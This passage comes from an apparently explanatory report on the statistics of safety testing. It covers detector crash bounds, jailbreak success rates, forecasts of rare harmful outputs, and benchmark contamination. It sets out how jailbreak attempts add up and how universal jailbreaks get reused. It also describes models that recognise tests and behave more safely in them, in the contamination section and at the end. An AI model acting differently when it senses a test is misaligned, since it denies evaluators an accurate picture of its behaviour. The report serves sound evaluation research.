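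Even that margin is too small, because Salay and colleagues calculate it with a normal approximation, which is unreliable for only three misses. An exact binomial interval at the same confidence has an upper limit of 15.4% instead of 11.0%. The chance of a hazardous approach in a crowded scene is then 3.7%, about 18 times their figure, and the overall bound rises to about one crash every 300 kilometres.

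Testing more crowded frames could lower the total bound without any change to the detector. If the developer tested 1,479 of them and the detector again missed 4.5%, the original method would give a bound about nine times lower. A developer who looked only at the two miss rates might instead focus on ordinary scenes, where the detector seems to do worse.

### When the same car stays invisible

The formula for 14 misses in 55 frames assumes that misses are independent, but Salay and colleagues doubt that this holds for unusual cars. If a car missed once stayed undetected for the whole approach, the chance of a hazardous approach in an ordinary scene would be up to 6.7%, 5,800 times the figure in the table.

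Real detectors probably fall between these extremes, but there is good reason to expect their misses to persist to some degree. *Vehicular Multi-object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* (2019) argues that detection depends mainly on lasting features of the object and its surroundings, and proposes that tracking software should estimate whether each object is detectable at all. Kaul and colleagues found a case in Argoverse 2, a public set of driving recordings, where a detector called BEVFusion failed to match a real vehicle in the car's own lane for about 16 seconds, or roughly 160 frames. BEVFusion missed 44% of cars in that dataset, but 160 misses in a row would be practically impossible if they were independent.

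Cars that the detector misses throughout the approach would dominate the risk even if they were very rare. If it missed one stopped car in a thousand this way, the chance of a hazardous approach in ordinary scenes would rise nearly 90-fold, to about one in a thousand. But the frame-level miss rate would rise by only about 0.1 percentage points, far too little to show up in a test of 1,479 frames.

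If misses were independent, the vehicle would be much safer than the bound suggests. The template counts any 14 misses as hazardous, but the tracker forgets a car only after nine misses in a row. At a miss rate of 6.7%, such a run would occur in about one ordinary approach in 800 million. If the tracker had already found the stopped car, the vehicle would easily meet the claim of one crash in ten million kilometres in such scenes. The same 5.2% score is therefore compatible with a vehicle that easily meets the claim and with one that falls short of it by a factor of a million.

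To find out which is closer to the truth, developers would need to run the detector on recordings of whole approaches and count the dangerous gaps, because testing more single frames can't settle it. This could quickly expose a serious problem, but it could not easily prove that none exists. With two approaches per kilometre, the claim allows one crash per 20 million approaches. By the rule of three, demonstrating a rate that low by statistics alone would take about 60 million approaches without a dangerous gap.

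### Other attempts at a linking argument

*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (Salvi, Trapp and Weiss, 2025) applied the same template to YOLOv5, a camera-based detector, and BDD100K, a public collection of road images. The paper first excluded two clusters of conditions in which the detector was unreliable, one of them clear nights on city streets with poor visibility. For the remaining conditions, it calculated a miss rate of 23%, including a sampling margin, and a bound of 5.1 × 10⁻⁴ crashes per frame.

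That is about 18 crashes an hour. Salvi and colleagues describe the same requirement for nine consecutive misses and five more, but their calculation treats one missed frame as a crash. This doesn't guarantee a cautious estimate. If each frame had an independent 23% chance of being missed, a 55-frame approach would contain at least 14 misses about 40% of the time. By the original template's criterion, the chance of a hazardous approach would then be higher than 23%. A per-frame rate can overstate or understate the per-approach rate, depending on how many misses it takes to create a hazard and how many frames an approach contains.

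A linking argument can also account for use outside the conditions the test covers. Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022) show this with a stop-sign detector in *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases*. Their target is for the detector to fail to report a stop sign, without warning that it may be wrong, less than 0.2% of the time. Establishing this with 99.99% confidence requires the detector to miss fewer than 149 stop signs in 100,000 images of German stop signs.

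But the car might cross into France, or Germany might redesign its signs. Kläs and colleagues estimate the probability of such out-of-scope use at 0.05% and assume that the detector always fails in those cases. The test then has to show a miss rate of at most 0.15%, which reduces the permitted number of misses to a little over 100. However many images the developer tests, this method can't support a target stricter than 0.05%, because out-of-scope failures alone would exceed it. The 0.05% estimate rests on both fleet data and expert judgement, so it needs as much scrutiny as the test result. The target comes from an analysis of the whole vehicle, which Kläs and colleagues take as given.

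### Benchmark scores and simulated driving

Despite its faults, mAP can predict how well a vehicle drives in simulation. Schreier, Renz and colleagues (2023), in *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*, trained eight types of laser-based detector and saved each one halfway through training and at the end, which gave them 16 detectors. They tested each detector with the same planning software on 36 busy urban routes in the CARLA simulator. They correlated several detection scores with the number of collisions and CARLA's driving score, which combines route completion with penalties for collisions and traffic violations.

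| Detection score | Correlation with driving score | Correlation with collisions |
|---|---|---|
| nuScenes Detection Score | 0.852 | 0.907 |
| Average precision | 0.805 | 0.903 |
| Average change in the planned path | 0.784 | 0.770 |

The correlations are shown as absolute values because better detection goes with fewer collisions. The nuScenes score combines average precision with errors in position, size, direction and speed. The last row measures how far detection errors move the planner's intended path, and it was surprisingly the worst of the three at predicting driving. Weighting average precision towards nearby objects raised its correlation with collisions to 0.955. This strongly supports using detection scores to choose among candidate detectors, especially since scoring a detector took about four minutes and driving the routes took three days. Schreier and colleagues caution that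 a different planner might depend on different information.

The evidence is less clear for scores of whole driving systems. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared published results from two benchmarks. NAVSIM scores a planned path of four seconds against recorded traffic, which does not react to the car. In Bench2Drive, the system drives 220 short routes in a simulator where other road users do react. Eight systems had complete results on both benchmarks.

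NAVSIM's composite score ranked the systems in nearly the same order as Bench2Drive's driving score, with a rank correlation of 0.90. The correlation was only 0.45 for NAVSIM's collision measure alone, compared with 0.83 for a measure of the car's progress along its route. An older kind of score, the distance between the planned path and the one a human drove, had no reliable relationship with driving performance in a similar comparison of seven systems.

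The weak result may be due to a ceiling effect. All eight systems scored between 97.8% and 99.5% on avoiding collisions, which leaves little room to tell them apart. SafeDrive had the best collision score but came fifth in simulated driving. Wang and colleagues attribute this to penalties for driving too slowly, but that is doubtful because they also say that the version of Bench2Drive behind these results reports slow driving separately from the driving score.

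Wang and colleagues compared the collision measure with a driving score that also rewards finishing the route, so the correlation of 0.45 does not mean that the measure is bad at predicting collisions. A collision with another vehicle multiplies the score for a route by 0.6, so a system that drives far and occasionally crashes can score higher than one that stops early. The correlations are also uncertain because they come from only eight systems. Rough 95% intervals run from 0.5 to 0.98 for the composite score and from −0.4 to 0.9 for the collision measure.

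### Why a correlation sets no limit on crashes

Even a perfect correlation would not support a claim such as "at most one crash in ten million kilometres", because correlation measures how closely differences in score track differences in crashes, not how often crashes occur. If every detector in the study by Schreier and colleagues had led to a thousand times as many crashes, the correlation would still be 0.955.

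Fitting a line to the data would give only a rough estimate of the number of collisions. With a correlation of 0.955, the typical prediction error is about 30% of the spread in collisions among the detectors. That error matters little when comparing a poor detector with a good one, but it is far too large for a claim that requires the number of collisions to be almost zero.

The simulated distance was also short, at 36 routes of about 1.5 kilometres each, or 54 kilometres in total. If a detector completed them once without a collision, the rule of three would put the upper bound on its collision rate at one every 18 kilometres. Such a study can't identify a detector that meets the claim, so it can't show what such detectors typically score. Without those scores, we can't calculate a likelihood ratio for the claim. A higher score is good evidence that one detector is safer than another, but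 high scores may be just as common among the better detectors that are still unsafe as among those that meet the claim.

A relationship within one family of systems might be more useful. Wang and colleagues cite work at Waymo in which the prediction errors of related planning models and their failures in simulation followed a power law as the models grew. A developer could use such a law to forecast a failure rate instead of a rank. But the law did not hold for models with different designs, and a developer would have to extrapolate it far beyond any measured failure rate.

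### Weighting errors by their danger

Researchers have proposed many scores that give dangerous errors more weight. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (Volk, Gamerdinger and colleagues, 2020) describes one that predicts whether an undetected object would come too close to the vehicle, and then estimates the impact speed. The metric multiplies the overall score by 0.75 if the likely result is a minor injury, 0.5 if it is a serious one, and zero if it is a death.

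*EPSM* (Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues, 2025) combines errors in detecting objects and lanes. It gives the worst missed object 16 times the normal weight and the second worst four times. In one simulated scene, the detector never detects a car approaching from the left. The F1 score, a standard average of precision and recall, stays between 0.76 and 0.93 because the detector finds nearly everything else, but the object safety score falls from 0.74 to 0.04 as the car gets closer.

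Across 159 simulated accident scenarios, recall averaged 0.95 and the combined safety score averaged 0.55. That gap exaggerates the problem with recall, because the combined score includes lane errors and the score for objects alone was 0.70. The errors also came from statistical models of sensors, not from real detectors. Gamerdinger and colleagues chose the weights to make serious errors stand out, so the combined score can rank perception systems, but it isn't a probability and can't be used to calculate crash risk.

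Kaul and colleagues measure errors in physical units instead. For a missed object, they calculate the hardest braking it would have required at any moment. For a phantom, an object that isn't there, they calculate how much speed the vehicle would have lost by braking for it. On the nuScenes driving recordings, the detection system AB3DMOT produced fewer phantom cars than another system, CenterPoint (36,239 versus 40,172), but its phantoms lasted longer and would have caused about 50% more unnecessary braking in total. Counting errors would therefore rank the two systems in the wrong order for anyone concerned about needless braking.

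In Kaul and colleagues' evaluation, between 65% and 93% of the errors fell below the thresholds for serious concern. The rest can't be read as a count of near-crashes, because the method doesn't account for lanes and flags any object that could conceivably reach the vehicle's path. About 90% of the missed cars it rated critical on nuScenes were off that path, typically more than 20 metres to the side. Kaul and colleagues therefore recommend using the scores to find failures worth a closer look, not to certify safety.

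The vehicle's planner can help identify which detection errors matter. In *Check Your Blind Spots*, Pham Cong, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) insert imaginary objects into a scene and record where one would change the planner's action. For a car driving at constant speed, those places form a corridor ahead. If the car is already braking as hard as it can, there are none, because another object could not make it brake harder. Their system examines these places, and the objects that the current action depends on, at high resolution. It used about a quarter of the pixels, and on about 98% of frames it chose the same action as a detector that processed the whole image at high resolution.

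A safety test could use the same method to count only the misses that would have changed what the vehicle did. The resulting score would be closer than mAP to the hazard-relevant error rate, and unlike a weighted score, it would be a frequency that a linking argument could use. The 98% measures agreement with another detector, which would include cases where both overlook the same stopped car, so it is not such a frequency.

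## Averages, subgroups and rare failures

A detector that never sees one stopped car in a thousand can have nearly the same miss rate as one without that fault, and still cause many times as many crashes. Averages can hide the same kind of difference between language models. Suppose that two chat assistants each give harmful answers to 1% of the harmful requests on a test. One of them, the even model, has a 1% chance of failing on any of these requests. The other, the patchy model, fails 95% of the time when a request comes in a particular disguise, and 0.05% of the time otherwise. Disguised requests make up 1% of the test, so the patchy model's mean harm rate is

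0.01 × 95% + 0.99 × 0.05% ≈ 1%.

| | Even model | Patchy model |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers per million requests like those on the test | about 10,000 | about 10,000 |
| Chance that an undisguised request succeeds within 100 tries | 63% | 5% |
| Chance that a disguised request succeeds on the first try | 1% | 95% |
| Harm rate if disguised requests become ten times as common | 1% | 9.5% |
| Harm rate if the developer blocks the disguise | about 1% | 0.05% |

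Neither model is safer for every purpose. The even model eventually helps almost anyone who keeps asking. The patchy model holds up much better against repeated requests, but it becomes the more dangerous of the two once the disguise is widely known. It is easier to fix, though, if the developer finds the disguise.

On a test of 1,000 prompts, both models would fail about ten times. A tester could tell them apart just by rerunning the failed prompts. The even model would probably pass all ten the second time, while the patchy model would fail about nine of them.

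Real models with similar scores also differ in this way. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five small open models on 313 undisguised harmful requests. The single most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of requests with both Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, and for 1.0% with Phi-4. Across 10,000 sampled answers per request, Llama gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of the requests, Qwen to 63.9% and Phi-4 to 27.1%.

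An automated judge graded these answers, and with so many samples, even rare errors could inflate the results. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, it would flag at least one answer to 63% of the requests. It probably errs less often than that, because a fifth model, Olmo-3-7B, had at least one flagged answer to only 17.9% of requests. Even if all of Olmo's flags were mistakes, the error rate would be only about one in 50,000. Most of Llama's increase is therefore probably real, unless the judge wrongly flags Llama's answers more often than Olmo's.

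### Failing subgroups inside a 99% score

The smaller a subgroup is, the higher its failure rate can be for a given overall score. If a model fails on 1% of all items, its failure rate on a subgroup can be as high as 1% divided by the subgroup's share of the items. That maximum is 10% for a subgroup with a tenth of the items, 20% for a twentieth and 100% for a hundredth.

A 1% failure rate can still affect many people. Suppose a service has a hundred million conversations a day, 1% of them in one minority language. A model that failed in all one million of those conversations could still score 99% on a test with the same mix of languages, although the relevant score for speakers of that language would be zero.

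The obvious remedy is to report a score for each subgroup, but small subgroups have few test items. A test of 520 prompts would contain only about five from a subgroup of 1%. If the model passed all five, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate for that subgroup would be 45%. Lowering the bound to 1% takes 299 prompts per subgroup with no failures, or about 6,000 for twenty subgroups. The car detector had the same problem, because crowded scenes accounted for most of its calculated risk but only 67 frames showed them.

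Testers can also score only the subgroups they have thought of. Languages and topics are easy to label in advance, but if nobody on the test team knows about a particular way of disguising requests, the failures it causes will look random.

### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

If each attempt to misuse a model has the same independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

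1 − (1 − p)^k.

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI safeguards, publishes current values of p in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. The tracker reports the chance that one jailbreak attempt, meaning a prompt or conversation designed to get round a model's safeguards, breaks through those against helping with chemical or biological weapons. The table shows two models from November 2026.

| Model and type of weapon | 1 attempt | 10 independent attempts | 100 independent attempts |
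|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, chemical | 1.4% | 13% | 76% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, biological | 2.9% | 25% | 95% |
| Gemini 4 Neon, chemical | 5.7% | 44% | 99.7% |
| Gemini 4 Neon, biological | 6.2% | 47% | 99.8% |

At 1.4% per attempt, an attacker would have an even chance of succeeding at least once after about 49 attempts, if the attempts were independent. Real attempts are not independent, because some attacks don't work on some models, so the last two columns show only how quickly a small rate could add up. If 1.4% of attacks always succeeded and the rest never did, an attacker who repeated one attack chosen at random a hundred times would still have only a 1.4% chance of success.

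Attackers can succeed more often than the formula predicts if they learn from each reply, and less often if their earlier messages make the model more likely to refuse. Cisco, which sells security products, compared single-message attacks with attacks spread over a conversation. The success rate against GPT-5.4 rose from 2.74% with a single message to 24.68% over a conversation. Against Nova Lite it fell by almost 35 percentage points, which could not happen if each message in a conversation were another independent attempt of the same kind.

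An attacker can also reuse a successful attack. In an earlier competition, Gray Swan found that an attack designed for one model often worked on others. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, measures what an attacker would have to spend to find a jailbreak that works reliably. The cost differed more than a hundredfold among four leading models. For GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, the testers found no universal jailbreak below an estimated $14,000. Once an attacker has such a jailbreak, further attempts cost little and mostly succeed, so for a determined attacker the cost of finding it matters more than the average success rate.

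Success was very uneven in Gray Swan's November 2026 competition. The 4,508 participants sent 5.7 million messages, an average of about 1,260 each, and 2.8% of the messages broke a model's safeguards. If each message had an independent 2.8% chance of success, someone who sent 100 would have a 94% chance of succeeding at least once. But only 1,179 participants, about a quarter, ever succeeded, averaging 133 breaks each. Many of the others may have given up after a few messages, but differences in skill and the reuse of successful attacks probably explain much of the gap.

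### Forecasting the worst query

A prompt that fails to elicit a harmful answer once might succeed one time in a thousand or one time in a trillion. A pass rate treats these prompts alike. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use the difference to forecast failures that a test is too small to contain. They define a query's elicitation probability as the chance that a randomly sampled answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. Their forecast has five steps:

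1. Measure the elicitation probability p of each test query.
2. Convert it to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises as p rises.
3. Fit a straight line, log S(ψ) = aψ + b, to the ten highest scores, where S(ψ) is the fraction of queries that score above ψ.
4. Extend the line to find the score that one query in n exceeds, ψ(n) = −(log n + b)/a. (The paper prints this formula with the wrong sign for b.)
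5. Convert that score back to a probability, exp(−exp(−ψ(n))). This is the forecast for the worst of n queries in deployment.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. Under fairly general conditions, the highest values in a large sample follow one of three types of distribution. For one of them, the Gumbel type, the logarithm of S falls along a straight line at high scores. Jones and colleagues assume that elicitation scores are of the Gumbel type, partly by analogy with how regularly language models improve with more training.

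Suppose, for example, that one query in 100 has an elicitation probability above 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has a probability above 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4, and the method assumes that it shrinks by a third again with every further tenfold increase in queries. The worst of 10,000 queries should then have an elicitation probability of about 0.2%, and the worst of 100,000 about 1.7%. A developer could foresee the problem even if every answer in the test was harmless.

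To check such forecasts, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. They drew evaluation sets of 100 to 1,000 queries and tried to forecast the worst query in separate deployment sets of 10,000 to 90,000. They tested two versions of Claude and their base models. Their method fitted a line to the top ten scores in the evaluation set, and for comparison they fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

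| Forecasts of the worst query | Line through the top ten | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Average error, in orders of magnitude | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Forecasts that were too low | 34% | 72% |

The line's forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. That is impressive for a test a hundredth the size of the deployment, but the misses can be very large. If both figures describe the same forecasts, the other 28% were wrong by at least 3.4 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of about 2,500. For deployments of 10,000 queries, increasing the evaluation set from 100 to 1,000 queries reduced the average error from 2.2 orders of magnitude to 1.3.

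The same line gives two other forecasts. One is the fraction of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold, such as one half. The average error here was about 0.8 orders of magnitude, compared with more than 3 for the bell curve. The other is the chance of at least one harmful answer when users send n queries and receive one answer to each,

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

This chance can be high even if no single query is very dangerous, as with the even model. Estimates from 1,000 evaluation queries were off by an average of 1.3 orders of magnitude, about half the bell curve's error.

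These experiments mostly measured the probability of one fixed sentence for each topic. This takes little compute, because a single pass through the model gives the exact probability, however small. But a model can convey the same information in many other sentences. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled at least a hundred answers per query and checked them for a telltale keyword. Forecasts of whether the worst query's elicitation probability would exceed one half were correct 75% of the time.

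The method assumes that test queries and deployment queries come from the same distribution. It accounts for the larger number of queries in deployment, but not for users who ask different things or attackers who adapt to the model. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that the method has this limitation and that their deployments were at most a thousand times larger than their tests.

### Importance sampling for rare answers

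The method in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* requires an elicitation probability for every query, and sampling thousands of answers to each query takes a lot of compute. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) contrasts such forecasts, which are suited to predicting when rare failures will emerge at scale, with methods that estimate the probability of an individual rare event.

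One such method is importance sampling. A tester makes an altered copy of the model that fails often, samples from the copy, and corrects for the alteration. Each harmful answer counts with the weight

probability of the answer from the real model / probability of the answer from the altered copy,

harmless answers count as zero, and the average over all samples estimates the real model's harm rate. Suppose that the altered copy gives harmful answers half the time, and is 5,000 times as likely as the real model to give each of them. The estimate is then 0.5/5,000, or one in 10,000. A sample of 500 answers from the real model would contain no harmful answer 95% of the time.

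Angell and colleagues make the altered copy by activation steering, which adds a vector to the model's internal state so that it refuses less. Their estimates matched direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. This makes it practical to measure many wordings of the same request. When another model produced 25 non-adversarial rewordings of each of 309 requests, the estimated harm probability often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one request, Llama's probability rose from about one in eight million to 28%. Their direct samples were far too few to confirm the lower figure, but a 28% rate would show up within a few tries.

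They also used the estimates from 30% of the rephrased requests to predict the worst cases among the other 70%, with good results. This test is easier than it sounds, because they split the rephrasings at random, so nearly every request in the larger set closely resembled one in the smaller set, and because the larger set was little more than twice the size. The results are therefore little evidence of how well the method would predict the worst cases among kinds of request that are new to the evaluator.

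In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) estimate the probabilities of much rarer events by training the altered copy instead of steering it. They tested the method in two small models on more than 300 events whose true probabilities they could check, such as the appearance of a certain word fragment. Some had probabilities as low as one in a billion. For the rarest events, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as direct sampling, with training included. With 128 samples per estimate, 95% of estimates for events with probabilities below one in ten million typically fell within a factor of about 16 of the true value.

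The estimate can be far too low if the altered copy has learned only some of the ways to fail. Suppose a model can leak a secret in plain words or in code, and 99% of the real leaks would be in code. If the copy almost never uses code, a typical sample contains only plain leaks, and the estimate comes out about a hundred times too low. The tester can't see the mistake in the sample, because the plain leaks all have reasonable weights. The estimate is still correct on average over many repetitions, since a very rare coded leak would carry an enormous weight, but a tester usually has only one set of samples. Yang and colleagues add a penalty that discourages the copy from concentrating on a few kinds of failure. They say they cannot certify from the observed weights that the copy covers the failures they have not observed.

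*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) describes a method that samples from the original model rather than an altered copy. As answers are generated, the method shifts its sampling effort to the partial answers that look most informative.

Outside testers often have no access to a model's internals. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, propose a way to estimate the probability of an unwanted behaviour from prompts and answers alone. The method generates random prompts, keeps those that bring the model closest to the behaviour, varies them, and repeats the process with a stricter threshold. The estimate is the product of the fractions kept in each round and the fraction of the final set that shows the behaviour. If a tenth of the prompts are kept in each of three rounds and half of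 the final set show the behaviour, the estimate is 0.1³ × 0.5, or one in 2,000.

Eshra and colleagues applied this method to GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to estimate how often the models produce excessively long answers, and needed as few as 200 evaluations. However, the prompts are strings of word fragments chosen by a mathematical rule, not things people ask. The researchers therefore present the probabilities as a common measure for comparing models, and warn against reading them as rates in deployment.

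### Training models to have forecastable failures

Better elicitation probabilities do not guarantee a good forecast of the worst query. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, analyse the error of the straight-line forecast and find three main sources:

- **Noise.** Nobody knows exactly how rare the top ten test queries are. With the usual way of estimating this, the forecast tends to be slightly too high, which fits the finding that only 34% of the original forecasts were too low.
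- **Curvature.** The true scores may not follow a straight line. If they rise faster than the line, the forecast is too low.
- **Missing kinds of query.** If the most dangerous kind of query is too rare to appear in the test, the line describes only the other kinds, and the forecast can be far too low.

When tested on real user prompts marked as toxic, the forecast was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. Each prompt was scored by the probability that the model's reply would begin with an offensive word. This result is more worrying than the original 34% because the prompts came from real users rather than a single query generator.

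No forecaster can predict failures on rare queries from behavior on common ones if the two are unrelated. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore train the model to make such failures easier to predict. They repeatedly split a large set of inputs into a small "test" set and a large "deployment" set, forecast the highest deployment scores from the test set, and adjust the model to reduce the forecast's squared error.

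A model can become more predictable by becoming worse. In one run without safeguards, the squared error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest probability of the failure rose from about 11% to over 50%. The main version of the method therefore blocks the part of each update that would make the model riskier on a given input.

The main language experiment is a game in which a small model must keep a password secret. Specially optimised attacks make up 0.32% of the prompts, so a test of 44 prompts usually contains none, while a deployment of 891 usually contains at least one. Training reduced the squared forecast error about 60-fold, so the error itself fell about eightfold. Training the model directly not to leak the password reduced the squared error less than sixfold.

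Both kinds of training also lowered the highest leak probability by about 40 orders of magnitude. At that level, the forecast's accuracy hardly matters for a release decision. A second experiment, with a simulated agent that must avoid rare traps, showed no clear advantage for the new method either. The new method reduced the squared error 14-fold, while training the agent to perform its task better reduced it 15-fold. However, the new method did better once the researchers also applied a statistical correction to both forecasts.

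A gentler version, which changes the model as little as possible, is a fairer test of the idea. On the toxic prompts, it cut the squared error by a factor of 3.2, so the typical error fell by a little under half. The forecast improved for 33 of 40 sets of prompts held back from training. The gain is useful but modest, and the training requires scoring as many inputs as a deployment would contain. Schwarzer and Niekum expect the training to be worthwhile mainly when developers need many forecasts from small tests.

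### How much more a small test can show

Measuring elicitation probabilities helps most when a test already contains the dangerous kind of query. Suppose an unsafe model gives harmful answers to only one kind of request, and only 1% of the time. Requests of that kind make up 1% of both the test and deployment. A safe model never gives harmful answers. The unsafe model would pass a test of 520 prompts, with one answer each, about 95% of the time, so a clean result raises the odds that a model is safe by a factor of only 1.05.

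If the tester could measure every prompt's elicitation probability accurately, the unsafe model would go undetected only if none of the 520 prompts were of the dangerous kind. That would happen about 0.5% of the time, so finding nothing would shift the odds 186-fold. The same prompts provide more evidence in this case because the result no longer depends on which answer the model happens to give.

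However, if only one request in 100,000 is of the dangerous kind, finding no failures in 520 prompts shifts the odds by a factor of just 1.005. Importance sampling over answers can't help with queries that aren't in the test. Only extrapolation gives any information about such queries, and only if their scores continue the line that the tested queries' scores follow.

Applying a test of 1,000 queries to the chat assistant with a hundred million conversations a day would also mean extrapolating over five orders of magnitude. Jones and colleagues expect the line to extend to much larger deployments, but nobody has checked it over that range.

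A forecast is more useful as a warning than as a reassurance. If a line fitted to the ten highest scores reaches a dangerous level well within the expected number of queries, the developer has good reason to investigate before release, even if no failures have been observed. A low forecast deserves less weight, because the test may be missing kinds of query that would raise it.

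## Contamination and test recognition

A test of 520 prompts shows how a model handles other prompts only if the model treats those prompts like any others. Otherwise the score can improve without the model becoming safer.

There are three ways for this to happen. The model may have memorised the test items. Its developer may have trained it on material in the style of a public test, so that it handles such items well and everything else as badly as before. Or the model may recognise tests and behave more safely in them. In a pure case of each, a retest shows which has happened:

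| Why the score is too good | New items in the same style | New items in another style | Items that pass for ordinary use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorised items | Errors reappear | Errors reappear | Errors reappear |
| Training aimed at the test's style | Few errors | Errors reappear | Errors reappear |
| Test recognition | Few errors | Few errors | Errors reappear |

The last column is a large part of the appeal of evaluations built from production data, such as OpenAI's simulated deployments.

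### The arithmetic of memorised items

A harmful prompt has no secret answer to learn, so memorisation takes a different form in a safety test than in an exam. Training has taught the model to refuse that particular wording, although it would still answer a rewording. Suppose that a share c of the items are like this and that the model passes all of them. Its errors then come only from the other items, so

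error rate on fresh items = observed error rate / (1 − c).

A score of 30 errors on 1,000 items favours an error rate of 2% over one of 5% by a factor of about 14. But if the model had memorised 400 of the items, it made all 30 errors on the other 600. Its error rate on those is 5%, and the result favours 5% over 2% by a factor of about 17,000.

If a model has memorised a fraction c of a benchmark's n items, a clean result on all n is only as informative as a clean result on n × (1 − c) unmemorised items. If a model had memorised 80% of AdvBench, only 104 of the 520 prompts would be informative. By the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on the harm rate would rise from about 0.6% to about 2.9%. At an unsafe rate of 1%, a clean run would shift the odds towards safety 1.7-fold instead of 14-fold.

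The formula assumes that the memorised items are a fair sample of the test. A developer who trains on past failures breaks that assumption. Suppose a model fails 10 of 1,000 prompts and the developer teaches it to refuse exactly those ten. The model now passes all 1,000. Since c is 1%, the corrected upper bound is about 0.3%, yet the model may still fail on 1% of new prompts.

### Evidence of contamination

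In 2024, researchers at Scale AI tested for contamination by writing about 1,200 new school mathematics problems, called GSM1k, to match the style and difficulty of GSM8K, a popular public benchmark. Several model families scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems, while the leading models of the time lost little. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of the GSM8K problems tended to drop further.

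We can estimate c from such a comparison by solving the formula for c. A model that gets 20% of the old problems wrong and 28% of the new ones might have memorised 1 − 20/28, or about 29%, of the old ones. The accuracy of the estimate depends on how closely the old and new problems match in difficulty, since harder new problems could produce the same gap.

The method needs far more prompts when harms are rare. If a model failed on 1% of fresh prompts but only 0.5% of published ones, half of the published prompts would be contaminated. Detecting that gap reliably would take about 3,700 prompts of each kind, as in Kaur's comparison of two models with those failure rates. Few safety benchmarks are that large, so heavy contamination could easily go unnoticed.

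Models that can search the web may also find a benchmark's answers during the test. In its system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic corrected two scores on BrowseComp, a benchmark of facts that are hard to find online. For a single agent, an improved detector flagged three unintended solutions that the first detector had missed. Anthropic marked all three wrong, and the score fell from 83.97% to 83.73%. For a team of agents, the detector flagged 11 problems. Anthropic removed the leaks and reran those problems, and the agents still solved eight, so the score fell only from 86.81% to 86.57%.

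A leaked answer therefore does not always change the result. When comparing search agents, 0.24 percentage points hardly matters, but it would matter for a claim about rare harm, because it amounts to one failure in about 420 cases.

Evaluators usually deal with known leaks by blocking the pages that contain them. Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos 5.1 includes an appendix with the blocklist for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. A blocklist works only for pages someone has already found, and every published discussion of a benchmark can create new leaks.

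### Detection and private test sets

Developers can search their training data for test items. Benchmark authors make this easier by putting a unique string of characters in their files, so that one search finds every copy that kept the string. Neither search reliably catches translated or reworded items.

Outsiders rarely have the training data, so they have to test the model for signs that it was trained on the benchmark. They can give it the first half of an item and see whether it completes the rest word for word. They can also check whether it assigns the items a higher probability in their published order than in a shuffled one, since a model that never saw the file should not systematically favor the published order. A positive result is good evidence of exposure, but a negative result is much weaker evidence against it, because a model can learn from an item without being able to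 recite it.

Keeping test items private prevents most memorisation, but it does not hide their style. ARC-AGI-1 is a set of puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from a few coloured grids. In the first version of its system card for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic wrote that it had trained the model only on the public training puzzles, and a figure showed scores on the public test puzzles. In November 2025, Anthropic corrected the card to state that it had trained on both public sets, reshuffled. It replaced the scores with results from a semi-private set that it had not trained on.

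The replacement scores rule out memorisation of the puzzles as an explanation. They are fair evidence that the model can solve new puzzles of this kind, but weaker evidence of general reasoning, because the model was trained on the public puzzles. AdvBench has the same limitation. It consists mostly of blunt one-sentence demands, so a model trained to refuse such demands would also pass a private test with 520 new ones, but might still answer the same requests when they are rephrased in the past tense.

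Private test sets also become less informative with repeated use. Suppose that a developer tests 20 versions of a model on the same 520 private prompts and releases the first that gives no harmful answers. If every version fails on 0.5% of such prompts, each has a 7% chance of passing all 520. If the runs were independent, the chance that at least one version passed would be 78%. The pass would therefore be very weak evidence of safety, even though no version was trained on the prompts. Versions of one model share many faults, so the real chance is probably lower, but readers can't adjust for the repeated testing unless the developer reports how many versions it tested.

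Private test items have two other drawbacks that are harder to quantify. Testers who send them to a company's hosted model also reveal them to the company. Readers also can't inspect the items to judge whether they measure the hazard, whereas they can inspect the public tasks in ShellBench.

### Signs that a model recognises a test

For Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026, Anthropic distinguished verbalised from latent test awareness. Awareness is verbalised if the model's reasoning or answer mentions an evaluation, and latent if tools that read the model's internal activity suggest it. One such tool turns the activity into short descriptions, such as "This appears to be a simulated AI safety evaluation".

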